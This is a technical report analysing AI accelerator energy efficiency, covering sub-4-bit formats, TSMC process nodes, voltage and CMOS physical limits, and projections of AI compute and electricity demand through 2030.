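Peak efficiency in a fixed number format will probably grow by about 17% a year from 2026 to 2030, within a range of 7% to 30%. Shorter formats supplied roughly half of the growth since 2017, but moving from 4 bits to 2 would at most double operations per joule. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the physical limit for conventional chips at about 240 times the efficiency of Nvidia's Rubin. Much of that gain would require supply voltages at which no transistor now in production works well.

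### Formats below 4 bits

If the energy of an operation is proportional to its number of bits, going from 4 bits to 2 doubles efficiency, and going from 2 to 1 doubles it again. These gains are upper limits, because scale factors and running totals don't use fewer bits when the values do. The estimates in the table keep NVFP4's 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers and use Horowitz's energies for the arithmetic, with a 32-bit addition after each multiplication.

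| Bits per value | Bits including scales | Saving in data moved, relative to 4 bits | Saving in multiply-add energy, relative to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

A 2-bit format would therefore cut energy per operation by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, depending on how much of a chip's energy goes to moving data. Designers could do somewhat better by adding up many short products before updating the long total, as Nvidia's research chip does. These savings assume that models still work at 2 bits, which nobody has shown for large models.

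Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that developers seem to have captured most of the easy gains from shorter formats, with "little or no room to shrink further". Nvidia's Bill Dally was more optimistic in his 2026 lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*. He said that chips can go "quite a bit less than four bits" and hinted that future Nvidia products will do so. He expected the step after FP4 to be harder than earlier ones, but saw "room for a bunch of doublings".

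Dally pointed out that one bit per number is not a strict minimum. Arithmetic coding gives common values short codes and rare values long ones, so the average can fall below one bit. A chip has to decode the values before multiplying them, though, so this method saves energy on storage and data movement but not on arithmetic.

He also described logarithmic numbers, which store only an exponent, but let it have a fractional part. Multiplying two of them only requires adding their exponents. In his example, the worst rounding error is 9% of the value, compared with 13% for a floating-point format of similar length. Adding logarithmic numbers is hard, but a chip can sort the products by the fractional part of the exponent, sum each group, and convert the sums once at the end. At 8 bits this could save a lot of energy. At 4 bits, multiplication takes only about a third of the multiply-add energy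 in Horowitz's figures, so removing it would improve efficiency by a factor of 1.5 at most.

Epoch AI and Dally disagree partly about what counts as a gain. Epoch AI is describing the number of bits in common formats, while Dally includes better ways of using the same bits. For example, he says that choosing the range of values well makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. That lets more models use 4-bit arithmetic, but it doesn't change the number of 4-bit operations per joule.

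### Control circuits and skipped zeros

Matrix instructions have already cut the control overhead to about 11%, so removing it entirely would make the arithmetic only about 12% more efficient.

Sparsity has more potential in theory, since many of the numbers in a neural network are close to zero, but it does not raise the dense figures used here. In his 2024 slides, Dally expected another factor of 10 from better sparsity, number formats and data movement combined, but did not say when or how much each would contribute. He estimated that more efficient and more specialized models would provide a further factor of 10 to 100. These models need fewer operations but do not reduce the energy per operation.

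### The next manufacturing processes

The table converts TSMC's stated power savings for its 2-nanometre process, N2, and its successors into annual rates. A saving of 30%, for example, raises efficiency by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. N3E is the version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process that entered volume production in late 2023.

| Step | Years of volume production | Power saved | Efficiency gain | Growth a year |
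|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3E to N2 | 2023 to 2025 | 25–30% | 1.33–1.43 | 15–20% |
| N2 to A14 | 2025 to 2028 | 25–30% | 1.33–1.43 | 10–13% |
| N3E to A16 | 2023 to 2027 | 46–49% | 1.84–1.95 | 16–18% |
| A16 to A12 | 2027 to 2029 | 25–30% (assumed) | 1.33–1.43 | 15–20% |

The N2 saving comes from Tom's Hardware, which reported that production began in the last quarter of 2025. TSMC (2025) promised savings of "up to" 30% when it announced A14, and a later table gives 25% to 30%. The A16 row combines two figures from TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI*. N2P, an improved 2-nanometre version, uses 36% less power than N3E, and A16 uses 15% to 20% less than N2P.

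A16 and A12 matter most for AI chips. Both deliver power through the back of the silicon wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that TSMC plans a new process for AI and other heavy computing every two years, and a smaller improvement for phone chips every year. TSMC has not published energy savings for A12. Tom's Hardware expects them to be similar to A14's savings over N2, and the table uses that estimate.

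Delays greatly affect these rates. TSMC originally scheduled A16 for 2026 and now expects volume production in 2027, though it says the process will be ready on time and the production date depends on customers. The later date reduces annual growth between N3E and A16 from 23–25% to 16–18%. A14 seems to be on schedule, since Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that TSMC still expected mass production in the second half of 2028.

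Minor versions of a process bring smaller gains than new generations. TSMC (2026) says N2U, a 2028 refinement of its 2-nanometre process, will use 8% to 10% less power than N2P. Its A13 process, due in 2029, reduces the area of an A14 design by 6%.

The path for AI chips from N3E to A12 gives an energy efficiency gain of 2.4 to 2.8 times in six years, or 16% to 19% a year. That is slightly slower than the 21% a year TSMC's figures gave for the previous decade. Finished chips will probably gain less.

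### Why supply voltage has nearly stopped falling

According to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, an essay by Intel engineers, operating voltage fell from 5 volts in the early 1990s to 1.2 volts around 2005. Switching energy is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so the voltage drop alone reduced switching energy 17-fold. Chips now run at roughly 0.7 volts, so lower voltage has reduced switching energy less than threefold since then.

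Leakage is still the main obstacle. Some electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier that should block them, so at room temperature the gate voltage has to change by at least

(*kT* ÷ *q*) × ln 10 = 60 millivolts

to change this leakage current by a factor of 10. Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *q* the charge of an electron.

Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts. About 0.2 volts of this makes the leakage current in the "off" state some 2,000 times smaller, and the other 0.3 volts drives enough current for the circuit to run fast. The theoretical minimum for a working switch is 0.036 volts. At that level, the "on" and "off" currents would differ by only a factor of four, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved.

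The total energy per calculation can rise as voltage falls, because the circuit slows down and its transistors leak current for longer. In one study, a multiplier circuit used the least total energy at about 0.2 volts.

Some improvement is still possible with ordinary transistors. In TSMC's N2 process, the gate surrounds the channel on all sides and controls it better. Dave Lammers of *Semiconductor Digest* reports TSMC's claim that N2 performs especially well below 0.6 volts, where it runs 20% faster. Going from 0.7 to 0.6 volts would reduce energy per operation by a factor of 1.36. IEEE's industry roadmap, IRDS (2020), projected that this kind of transistor would allow one voltage reduction but not a new series of them. For 2026 to 2034, it identified no remaining solution for power except transistors that beat the 60-millivolt limit.

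Such transistors exist in laboratories. *2D Canonical Approach for Beating the Boltzmann Tyranny Using Memory* (Silva, Pradhan and Hartmann, 2025) cites devices that needed less than 30 millivolts for a tenfold change in current, and one that needed 2.3 millivolts. But a transistor must also carry enough current, and the Intel engineers write that tunnel transistors, a leading candidate, have always carried too little and have improved less than researchers projected. They call for a new transistor that works below 0.3 volts, where switching would take less than a fifth of the energy it takes at 0.7 volts, but they do not identify a design that is ready.

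Chip makers could also reduce energy per operation by running today's transistors at lower voltage and accepting lower speed. They did not because, at 2023 prices, this would have cost more than it saved. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000, while running it at full power for five years cost about $3,000. Halving the electricity would save $1,500 per chip, far less than the price of the extra chips needed to make up for the lost speed. Lower voltage becomes more attractive when a site can't get more power.

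### The ceiling for conventional chips

CMOS is the type of circuit in nearly all digital chips. Ho and colleagues estimated its maximum efficiency by adding the energy used by transistors and wires:

energy per operation = *Q* × *S* + *C* × *L* × *W* × *V*²

Each symbol has a range of plausible values for a chip at the limit of the technology. The last column gives the geometric midpoint of each range.

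| Quantity | Range | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| *Q*, energy per transistor switch (attojoules) | 0.03–1 | 0.17 |
| *S*, switches per 4-bit operation | 30–3,000 | 300 |
| *C*, wire capacitance (picofarads per metre) | 20–200 | 63 |
| *L*, length of each wire (nanometres) | 12.5–190 | 49 |
| *W*, wires charged per operation | 30–3,000 | 300 |
| *V*, supply voltage (volts) | 0.1–0.6 | 0.24 |

The lowest estimate, 30 switches, is based on a 4-bit integer multiplier. Its AND gates and adders need about 368 transistors, which Ho and colleagues rounded down to 300 to allow for a tighter design, and about 10% of transistors switch in a typical cycle. The highest estimate allows for control circuits and other overhead. A product like the H100 has far more of both, with about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle.

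With the middle values, transistors use 52 attojoules per operation and wires use 55, for a total of 107. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from all the ranges many times and got 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or about 213 attojoules each. This is higher than 107 because either the transistor or the wire energy is often well above its middle value and makes up most of the total. They omitted leakage, which they calculated would usually be small.

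Rubin performs 1.94 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule at an assumed 1,800 watts, so the estimated ceiling is 242 times higher. The ceiling is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction (one standard deviation), which gives a range of 48-fold to about 1,200-fold for the remaining gain. If efficiency grows 20% a year, a 48-fold gain would take 21 years and a 242-fold gain 30 years.

Ho and colleagues reported a remaining gain of 207-fold over the H100 at 16 bits. They divided the 4-bit ceiling by 16 to convert it to 16 bits, assuming that energy grows with the square of a number's length. Shorter numbers improve the efficiency of whole chips by much less than this assumption implies. By the same conversion, the H100's 16-bit efficiency would equal 22.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, which is more than Rubin achieves at 4 bits four years later. At 16 bits, the converted ceiling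 is 132 times Rubin's efficiency.

The voltage assumption affects the result most clearly. At 0.7 volts, with the middle values for everything else, the wires use 450 attojoules instead of 55, and the ceiling is about 100 times Rubin's efficiency. If wire capacitance also stays at today's 200 picofarads per metre, the ceiling is only about 35 times Rubin's. Ho and colleagues found that this capacitance had not changed meaningfully in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. At 0.7 volts, this capacitance gives 98 femtojoules per millimetre of wire, close to Dally's round figure of 100. Smaller transistors save wire energy mainly because they are closer together.

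The model mostly covers wires inside the arithmetic unit. A finished chip also spends energy exchanging data with memory and other chips, so its efficiency limit will be lower. Nvidia's 4-bit research chip shows how much of the gap is due to such overheads and to voltage. It reached 95.6 trillion operations per joule, within a factor of 49 of the ceiling, although half of its inputs were zero.

Other published limits on efficiency are much lower. Katti and colleagues put the floor for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules per operation. They cite Ho and colleagues among their sources, but the efficiency ceiling in the Ho paper corresponds to 0.2 femtojoules per operation at 4 bits and about 3.4 at 16 bits. Rubin already uses 52 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation, so 100 can't be a general floor for short formats.

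### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

*kT* ln 2 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin

A joule could therefore erase at most 3.48 × 10²⁰ bits. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) compares this figure with the efficiency of current chips, but the units differ because an arithmetic operation involves many bits. Even if a 4-bit operation erased 300 bits, the minimum energy would be about 1/60,000 of what Rubin uses.

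Errors would become a problem long before chips reached this limit. If a switch used little more than the Landauer energy, random heat would often flip it. Mamaluy and colleagues put the practical minimum for reliable logic at about 100 *kT*, or 0.4 attojoules, per switch. A current transistor uses roughly 100 times more. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so they might work with slightly less than 100 *kT* per switch.

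Landauer's limit does not apply to circuits that avoid erasing information. Reversible, or adiabatic, designs move charge gradually and recover some of the energy for the next step. Ho and colleagues left these designs out because using them would mean substantially redesigning chips.

### Bringing memory and processors closer together

Outside the arithmetic, the most obvious way to save energy is to reduce the energy used to move data. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that reaching off-chip memory takes about a thousand times as much energy as an on-chip operation, and argues for placing memory and computation closer together. The argument is sound, but the ratio relies on old 45-nanometre figures, which work out to 20 to 41 picojoules per bit for off-chip memory access. Ho and colleagues give about 5 picojoules per bit for recent chips.

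A B200 reading memory at full speed moves 8 trillion bytes, or 64 trillion bits, a second. At 3.2 to 5 picojoules per bit, this takes 205 to 320 watts, or a fifth to a third of the chip's rated power. If stacking memory on top of the processor halved the energy per bit, the chip would use 10% to 16% less power and do 11% to 19% more work per joule. The benefit would be larger when a language model writes text for a few users.

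Distance also matters within a chip. In Dally's example, reading from a small memory nearby takes 5 picojoules, while reading from a large one spread across the chip takes 50. The extra 45 picojoules go to carrying the address out and the data back. TSMC plans to stack A14 chips from 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area as in stacked N2 chips. The main obstacle is heat, which is harder to remove from the lower layers.

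### Optical links

Sending data over longer distances takes less energy with light than with electrical signals. Data centres already connect racks with optical fibres, but the parts that convert between electrical signals and light usually plug into the edge of a circuit board. TSMC is moving these parts into the chip package, with production beginning in 2026. It says this doubles power efficiency and cuts delay tenfold compared with the pluggable version.

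Network switches and management computers take about 9% of a data centre's power, so halving their consumption would save less than 5% of the total. Peak operations per joule for a single chip would barely change. Better links can still raise achieved efficiency, since chips draw power while they wait for data.

### Analog and neuromorphic chips

In most designs for arithmetic inside memory, each cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. A voltage represents the input, and the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance. Currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The weights stay in place, and a single step performs a column of multiplications and additions.

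The inputs and outputs are usually digital, so the chip needs converters at both ends. The energy they use can cancel much of the saving. Suppose a column has 256 cells and converting its output takes 10 picojoules. The column does 512 operations per conversion, so the conversion adds about 20 femtojoules to each. That is nearly 40% of the energy Rubin uses for a 4-bit operation. Longer columns spread this energy over more operations, but they require a more precise converter, which uses more energy.

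Results from real chips are less impressive than the principle suggests. The table uses figures that Katti and colleagues collected for the first three chips, and dense 8-bit figures for Nvidia's.

| Chip | Approach | Process | Trillions of operations per joule | Trillions of operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM HERMES, high precision | Analog, in memory | 14 nm | 2.5 | 16 |
| IBM HERMES, low precision | Analog, in memory | 14 nm | 9.8 | 63 |
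| Intel Loihi 2 | Digital, neuromorphic | 7 nm | 15 | 34 |
| SpiNNaker2 | Digital, neuromorphic | 22 nm | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Nvidia H100 | Digital | 5 nm class | 2.8 | 1,979 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Digital | 3 nm | 9.7 | 17,500 |

The HERMES figures are its speed divided by the power of the whole chip, including converters. In its low-precision mode, HERMES matches Rubin's 8-bit efficiency despite being made on a much older process. In its high-precision mode, it is slightly less efficient than the H100. The H100 is also more than five times as fast per square millimetre, even when HERMES runs in its low-precision mode.

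Katti and colleagues consider converter energy a secondary problem for HERMES, though they do not report it separately. They are more concerned that the chip's memory cells vary and that it stores few weights for its size. HERMES also lacks the large external memory and fast links included in Nvidia's power ratings, so a complete analog product would be less efficient than the figures in the table.

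Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by sending signals only when something changes. Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 do this with ordinary digital circuits. Mamaluy and colleagues point out that these chips have the same physical limits as other CMOS chips, and that their advantage comes from doing less work on suitable tasks. Katti and colleagues think neuromorphic chips are unlikely to run beside Nvidia's in data centres soon, and see small robots and sensors as better uses.

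Mamaluy and colleagues argue that analog circuits could reach 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, and that better digital switches alone could not. Rubin's 52 femtojoules at 4 bits is already in that range, though only at peak efficiency. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that real AI services on recent Nvidia systems use 100 to 1,000 femtojoules per operation. Analog designs therefore have to beat digital chips that are still improving, and no analog design seems likely to affect the efficiency of large AI chips before 2030.

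### A range for growth to 2030

The estimate below starts with Rubin in 2026 and multiplies the likely gains over four years.

| Source of the gain | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Chip design and packaging | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Total at a fixed format | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| **Growth a year, fixed format** | **7%** | **17%** | **30%** |
| Format shorter than 4 bits | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
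| **Growth a year, lowest format** | **7%** | **17%** | **44%** |

The middle case for the process assumes that the best chips of 2030 use A16. It applies TSMC's saving to 70% of the chip's power and assumes no improvement in the other 30%, which goes to memory and links. The low case assumes that a faster clock uses up about a third of that gain. The high case assumes that A12 arrives on time and that AI chips adopt it within a year.

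The design row is based on the change from the B200 to Rubin. Rubin does 2.2 times as many 4-bit operations per joule, of which the newer process accounts for a factor of about 1.4 and design for the remaining 1.6. The high case assumes the same design gain again, and the middle case assumes roughly half as many doublings. The low case assumes no design gain, as happened at 16 bits, where Rubin's higher rated power cancelled out its extra speed.

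Efficiency grows faster than Moore's law's 41% a year only in the high case for the lowest-precision format, which requires models to work with about 2 bits. If they can't, growth for the lowest-precision format slows to the rate for a fixed format. Starting from Rubin's 19.4 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, the middle case reaches about 36 trillion in 2030, and the high case with shorter numbers reaches 84 trillion. Both are below 2% of Ho and colleagues' estimated ceiling, so engineering and cost will limit progress this decade well before physics does.

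Official goals are much higher. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) aims to make AI training and inference 1,000 times more efficient in ten years, which means doubling efficiency every year. Mamaluy and colleagues cite a US Department of Energy roadmap that aims for a 100-fold improvement in one decade and 1,000-fold in two, or 58% and 41% a year. AMD's goal for 2030 requires the efficiency of a whole rack to grow 65% a year. These targets can include gains from software, better models or faster links, so operations per joule would not have to grow as fast to meet them.

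The range also assumes that chipmakers keep choosing speed over efficiency about as often as they do now. If they ran their chips at lower voltages because power was scarce, efficiency could grow faster than 30% a year at a fixed format without any new technology, but each chip would do less work.

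## What does this mean for growth in AI compute?

AI computing capacity has grown much faster than energy efficiency, so AI's power use has grown too. If the capacity of newly sold chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, power use must grow about 1.8-fold a year if efficiency improves by 40% a year, and about 2.2-fold if it improves by 15%. Even with 1.8-fold growth, AI would use about 15% of the world's electricity by 2030, several times what the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects all data centres to use.

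### The growth identity

Three quantities determine how much computing a group of chips does:

operations per second = watts × peak operations per joule × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak efficiency that the chips achieve on real work. Since the three quantities multiply, so do their growth factors:

growth in compute = growth in power × growth in efficiency × growth in utilization

Utilization can't exceed 100%, so it can't drive growth for long. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model of inference to 111 benchmark runs and found that Nvidia's chips reached about 65% of their listed speed when arithmetic was the limit. Raising that to 100% would be a one-time gain of a factor of about 1.5. Most capacity statistics add up data-sheet speeds and ignore utilization, so only power and peak efficiency affect them.

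Compute and efficiency have to be measured in the same number format to calculate the required power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip to H100-equivalents by its dense 8-bit speed, so the matching efficiency figure is the fixed-format trend at 8 bits. Dividing 8-bit compute growth by the lowest-format trend of 53% a year would underestimate the required power.

### How fast compute and power have grown

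Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The estimate comes from a trend fitted to quarterly sales, including the rush to buy H100s in 2023, when quarterly sales of capacity grew about sixfold. Since 2024, sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year, or doubled every nine months. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Rubin. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate.

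Three sets of data cover both compute and power, so dividing one growth rate by the other gives the efficiency growth they imply:

| Data | Compute growth a year | Power growth a year | Implied efficiency growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 33% |
| Record data centre since mid-2024 | 3.3-fold | 2.3-fold | 43% |
| Chips sold, third quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | 3.0-fold | 2.0-fold | 49% |

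The first row uses Epoch AI's doubling times of nine months for performance and 13 months for power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the underlying data on more than 500 systems and attributes the growth to using more chips as well as better ones. For the second row, Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten. If the true doubling times are within half a month of these rounded figures, the implied efficiency growth could be anywhere from 26% to 63% a year.

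The third row adds up Epoch AI's sales estimates chip by chip, leaving out Amazon's first Trainium, which has no power figure. The efficiency of the average new chip rose from 2.4 to 3.6 trillion 8-bit operations per joule in a year. Most of that gain came from the switch from the H100 to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which happens once per generation. Some came from the decline of the H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia made for China under US export rules. The H20 accounted for 10% of the power of chips sold in late 2024 but only 3% of the compute, and a year later Nvidia had almost stopped selling it. Without the H20, efficiency grew 38%. So none of the three rows is good evidence that the fixed-format trend has risen above its long-run rate of about 20% a year.

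Growth in the size of the largest data centers may also be about to slow. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site, run by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Doubling every ten months would bring the largest site to about 3,600 megawatts by then. Companies could still announce a larger site, but they would have to build it within about 18 months.

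### Three cases to 2030

If compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and utilization stays the same, power has to grow each year by a factor of 2.5 divided by that year's efficiency gain, also expressed as a factor. The starting point is 30 gigawatts, Epoch AI's estimate of the power needed to run all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. That estimate multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling.

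| Efficiency growth a year (8-bit) | Power growth a year | Power at the end of 2030 (gigawatts) | Share of world electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.8-fold | 545 | 15% |
| 27% | 2.0-fold | 890 | 25% |
| 15% | 2.2-fold | 1,460 | 40% |

The 40% case uses Epoch AI's headline rate, which is about the same as Moore's law. The 15% case is slightly below the 17% a year that seems most likely for 2026 to 2030. The last column assumes that every chip runs at full power all year. Its figure for world demand comes from IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, in which 950 terawatt-hours is about 3% of the total in 2030.

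That 950 was the IEA's April 2026 projection for all data centres, up from 485 in 2025. Its November outlook raised the figure to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is an average of 114 gigawatts. The most favourable of the three cases needs almost five times as much for AI alone.

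It is more informative to do the calculation in reverse and estimate how much compute the IEA's projected power would support. The IEA expects electricity demand from AI to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year, according to w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026).

| Efficiency growth a year (8-bit) | Compute growth a year | Total growth in compute, 2025 to 2030 |
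|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7-fold | 16-fold |
| 27% | 1.6-fold | 10-fold |
| 15% | 1.4-fold | 6-fold |

At 2.5-fold a year, compute would grow 98-fold over the same five years. Because power only triples in this table, efficiency supplies 39% to 60% of the doublings in compute, compared with 15% to 37% in the first table, where compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

The IEA's projection and Epoch AI's trend can't both hold until 2030. Epoch AI's own figure for 2030 is also below its trend. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) suggests that US AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues. The United States has received 72% of AI compute since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so its share of the 30 gigawatts was about 22. Going from 22 to 100 in five years requires 36% growth a year, far below the annual doubling of data-centre power that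 Ostrovsky also reports.

The IEA's figures may be too low, though. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, electricity use by all data centres rose 17% that year, which works out to an increase of 8 gigawatts in average power. AI chips sold in the first three quarters of 2025 would need nearly 14 gigawatts at full power. Delays in installing chips and running them below full power probably explain much of the gap, so some of the electricity demand from chips already sold had yet to show up in the 2025 total.

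### Watts per dollar

Epoch AI finds that the watts bought with each dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat. The reason follows from two quantities that the report on chip prices tracks separately:

watts per dollar = (operations per second per dollar) ÷ (operations per joule)

If both improve at the same rate, the ratio doesn't change. Epoch AI's price and power estimates for Nvidia's chips show this happening:

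| Chip | Price | Rated power (watts) | Billions of 8-bit operations a second per dollar | Trillions of 8-bit operations per joule | Watts per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $12,000 | 400 | 52 | 1.6 | 33 |
| H100 | $25,000 | 700 | 79 | 2.8 | 28 |
| B200 | $37,000 | 1,200 | 135 | 4.2 | 32 |
| B300 | $43,000 | 1,400 | 116 | 3.6 | 33 |

*The B200 and B300 figures are for the higher-power versions.*

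Nothing in physics requires this. Denser transistors and better matrix circuits raise both measures, but Nvidia sets its prices partly by what customers will pay. Google pays its suppliers about $11,700 for a 960-watt TPU v7, or 82 watts per $1,000, and the figure for Amazon's Trainium2 is 125. These figures are high because the chips' cost includes no Nvidia profit margin, not because the chips use far more energy per operation. As Google and Amazon bought more of their own chips, the average across all makers rose from about 37 watts per $1,000 in late 2024 to 41 a year later.

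Spending is a good guide to power because the ratio between them is steady. The IEA reports that five large technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend 75% more in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar grows 32% a year, doubling every 2.5 years. Together, these rates imply 2.3-fold growth in new compute (1.75 × 1.32), close to the 2.5-fold trend. The match is rough because the spending includes buildings and other equipment.

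If spending stopped growing, sales of new computing capacity would grow only about 32% a year. Power use would keep rising, because each year's purchases add to the chips already running. In the third quarter of 2025, companies bought chips with a combined rated power of 2.1 gigawatts. Buying at that pace until the end of 2030 would add about 21 gigawatts of data-centre capacity a year and bring the total to around 136 gigawatts, if no chips retired. The IEA's November outlook implies that AI facilities will draw about 44 gigawatts more on average in 2030 than in 2025. That would require spending on chips to fall below its 2025 level at some point, or many chips to retire or run well below their rated power.

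The same ratio shows why 2.5-fold growth is hard to sustain. In the 40% case, the chips added in 2030 alone would cost about $2.3 trillion, or 11 times the annual rate of spending in late 2025. Money could therefore run short before electricity does. The IEA says data-centre growth depends on investors' expected returns and general financing conditions.

### Will power be the limit?

In December 2025, four researchers at Epoch AI argued that power in the United States is "less of a bottleneck than you think". Ostrovsky makes a similar argument, based mainly on cost. Electricity is cheap compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can afford to pay extra for power. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, uses Epoch AI data in which energy is 10% of a training cluster's cost, servers 71% and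 networking 19%. At those shares, doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by only 10%.

High prices can bring in supply that would otherwise be uneconomic. Ostrovsky's example is xAI, which used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. The existing grid also has spare capacity outside a few peak hours. If data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25%, the equivalent of shutting down for 22 hours a year, the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. Ostrovsky admits that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

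The opposing argument is that supplies of power and equipment may not grow quickly enough. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) says AI is "hitting real-world speed bumps" and attributes its nearly unchanged outlook for 2030 since 2025, despite soaring investment, to bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains. Enlit reports the IEA's finding that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and should rise another fourfold by 2027, which increases demand for transformers and power electronics. In November, the IEA said that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support.

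Paying more does not shorten the wait for a transformer by much if every factory that makes them is full. But a company can avoid the wait for a grid connection by running gas turbines on site, and Ostrovsky says AI companies have done this for that reason. The growth in record sites since 2024 also suggests that power had not stopped the largest builders by late 2026. The cost argument seems right for a few rich companies over two or three years. It is weaker for the whole industry and for the hundreds of gigawatts in the three cases above, since many buyers would be competing for the same turbines.

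Shortages other than power also limit AI compute. Epoch AI thinks high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025, and the IEA's November list includes memory and chip packaging. Efficiency helps most when power is the tightest limit, because a site's computing capacity then rises in proportion to operations per joule. According to IFP's server specifications, a fixed power supply supports 1.5 times as much 8-bit computing with B300s as with H200s, which are upgraded H100s with the same arithmetic speed. If the B300s can do all the work at 4 bits, the ratio rises to 4.6.

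### Does scaling require repeated efficiency doublings?

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that efficiency has to keep doubling for AI to keep improving through greater scale. The argument starts with the scaling law for training, in which a model's loss falls toward a floor as compute increases:

loss = floor + *K* × compute^(−*κ*)

Here *K* and *κ* are constants, and Lu uses *κ* = 0.063. Because this exponent is small, each further reduction in loss takes many times more compute. Lu interprets compute as "logical compute", the work that a plain version of the model would need if it used all its parameters for every token and one number format throughout. The energy needed is then

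energy = logical compute ÷ efficiency

and efficiency is roughly the product of four factors:

| Factor | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Silicon | Energy used by transistors and memory |
| Numerical | Shorter number formats |
| Architectural | Models that skip part of the work, for example by running only a few experts per token |
| Systems | Software, communication between chips, scheduling and utilization |

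The first two factors correspond roughly to the fixed-format trend and the gain from shorter formats. From the V100 to the B200, they contributed gains of 5.4x and 4x, or 0.63 doublings a year combined. Lu's systems factor is mostly utilization. The architectural factor is not part of operations per joule, since it reduces the number of operations.

To show how efficiency affects progress, Lu assumes that the power available each year stays constant. If efficiency doubles *β* times a year, the compute accumulated after *t* years, relative to one year's compute at the starting rate, is

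1 + (2^(*βt*) − 1) ÷ (*β* ln 2)

The assumption of constant power is the weakest part. If power also doubles *π* times a year, the same formula holds with *β* + *π* in place of *β*, so doubling power has the same effect as doubling efficiency. The table applies this to ten years of growth. Excess loss is the part of the loss above the floor.

| Power | Efficiency | Accumulated compute | Excess loss remaining |
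|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 11 | 86% |
| Constant | Doubles every two years | 90 | 75% |
| Doubles every year | Constant | 1,480 | 63% |
| Doubles every year | Doubles every two years | 31,500 | 52% |

A decade of power growth with no efficiency gains reduces the loss more than a decade of efficiency growth at the pace of Moore's law with constant power. Recent growth in compute has also come mostly from more power, though efficiency has helped. Of the doublings in compute sold between late 2024 and late 2025, 63% came from more power and 37% from better efficiency. For leading supercomputers since 2019, power accounted for 69% of the doublings.

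Lu's argument is much stronger over a longer period, because power can't keep doubling. If power use started at 30 gigawatts and doubled every year, it would take about seven years to reach all the electricity the IEA expects the world to need in 2030. Once power stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as efficiency. If efficiency improves by 17% a year, compute would double every 4.4 years, whereas newly sold capacity now doubles every nine months.

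Better algorithms are a second alternative to more efficient chips. Lu cites an estimate by Hernandez and Brown that the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. That is equivalent to efficiency doubling 0.75 times a year, which is faster than chip efficiency grew from the V100 to the B200, even with shorter formats. Lu also cites a 280-fold fall in the price of running a model at GPT-3.5's level between late 2022 and late 2024, but part of that fall may be due to competition between sellers.

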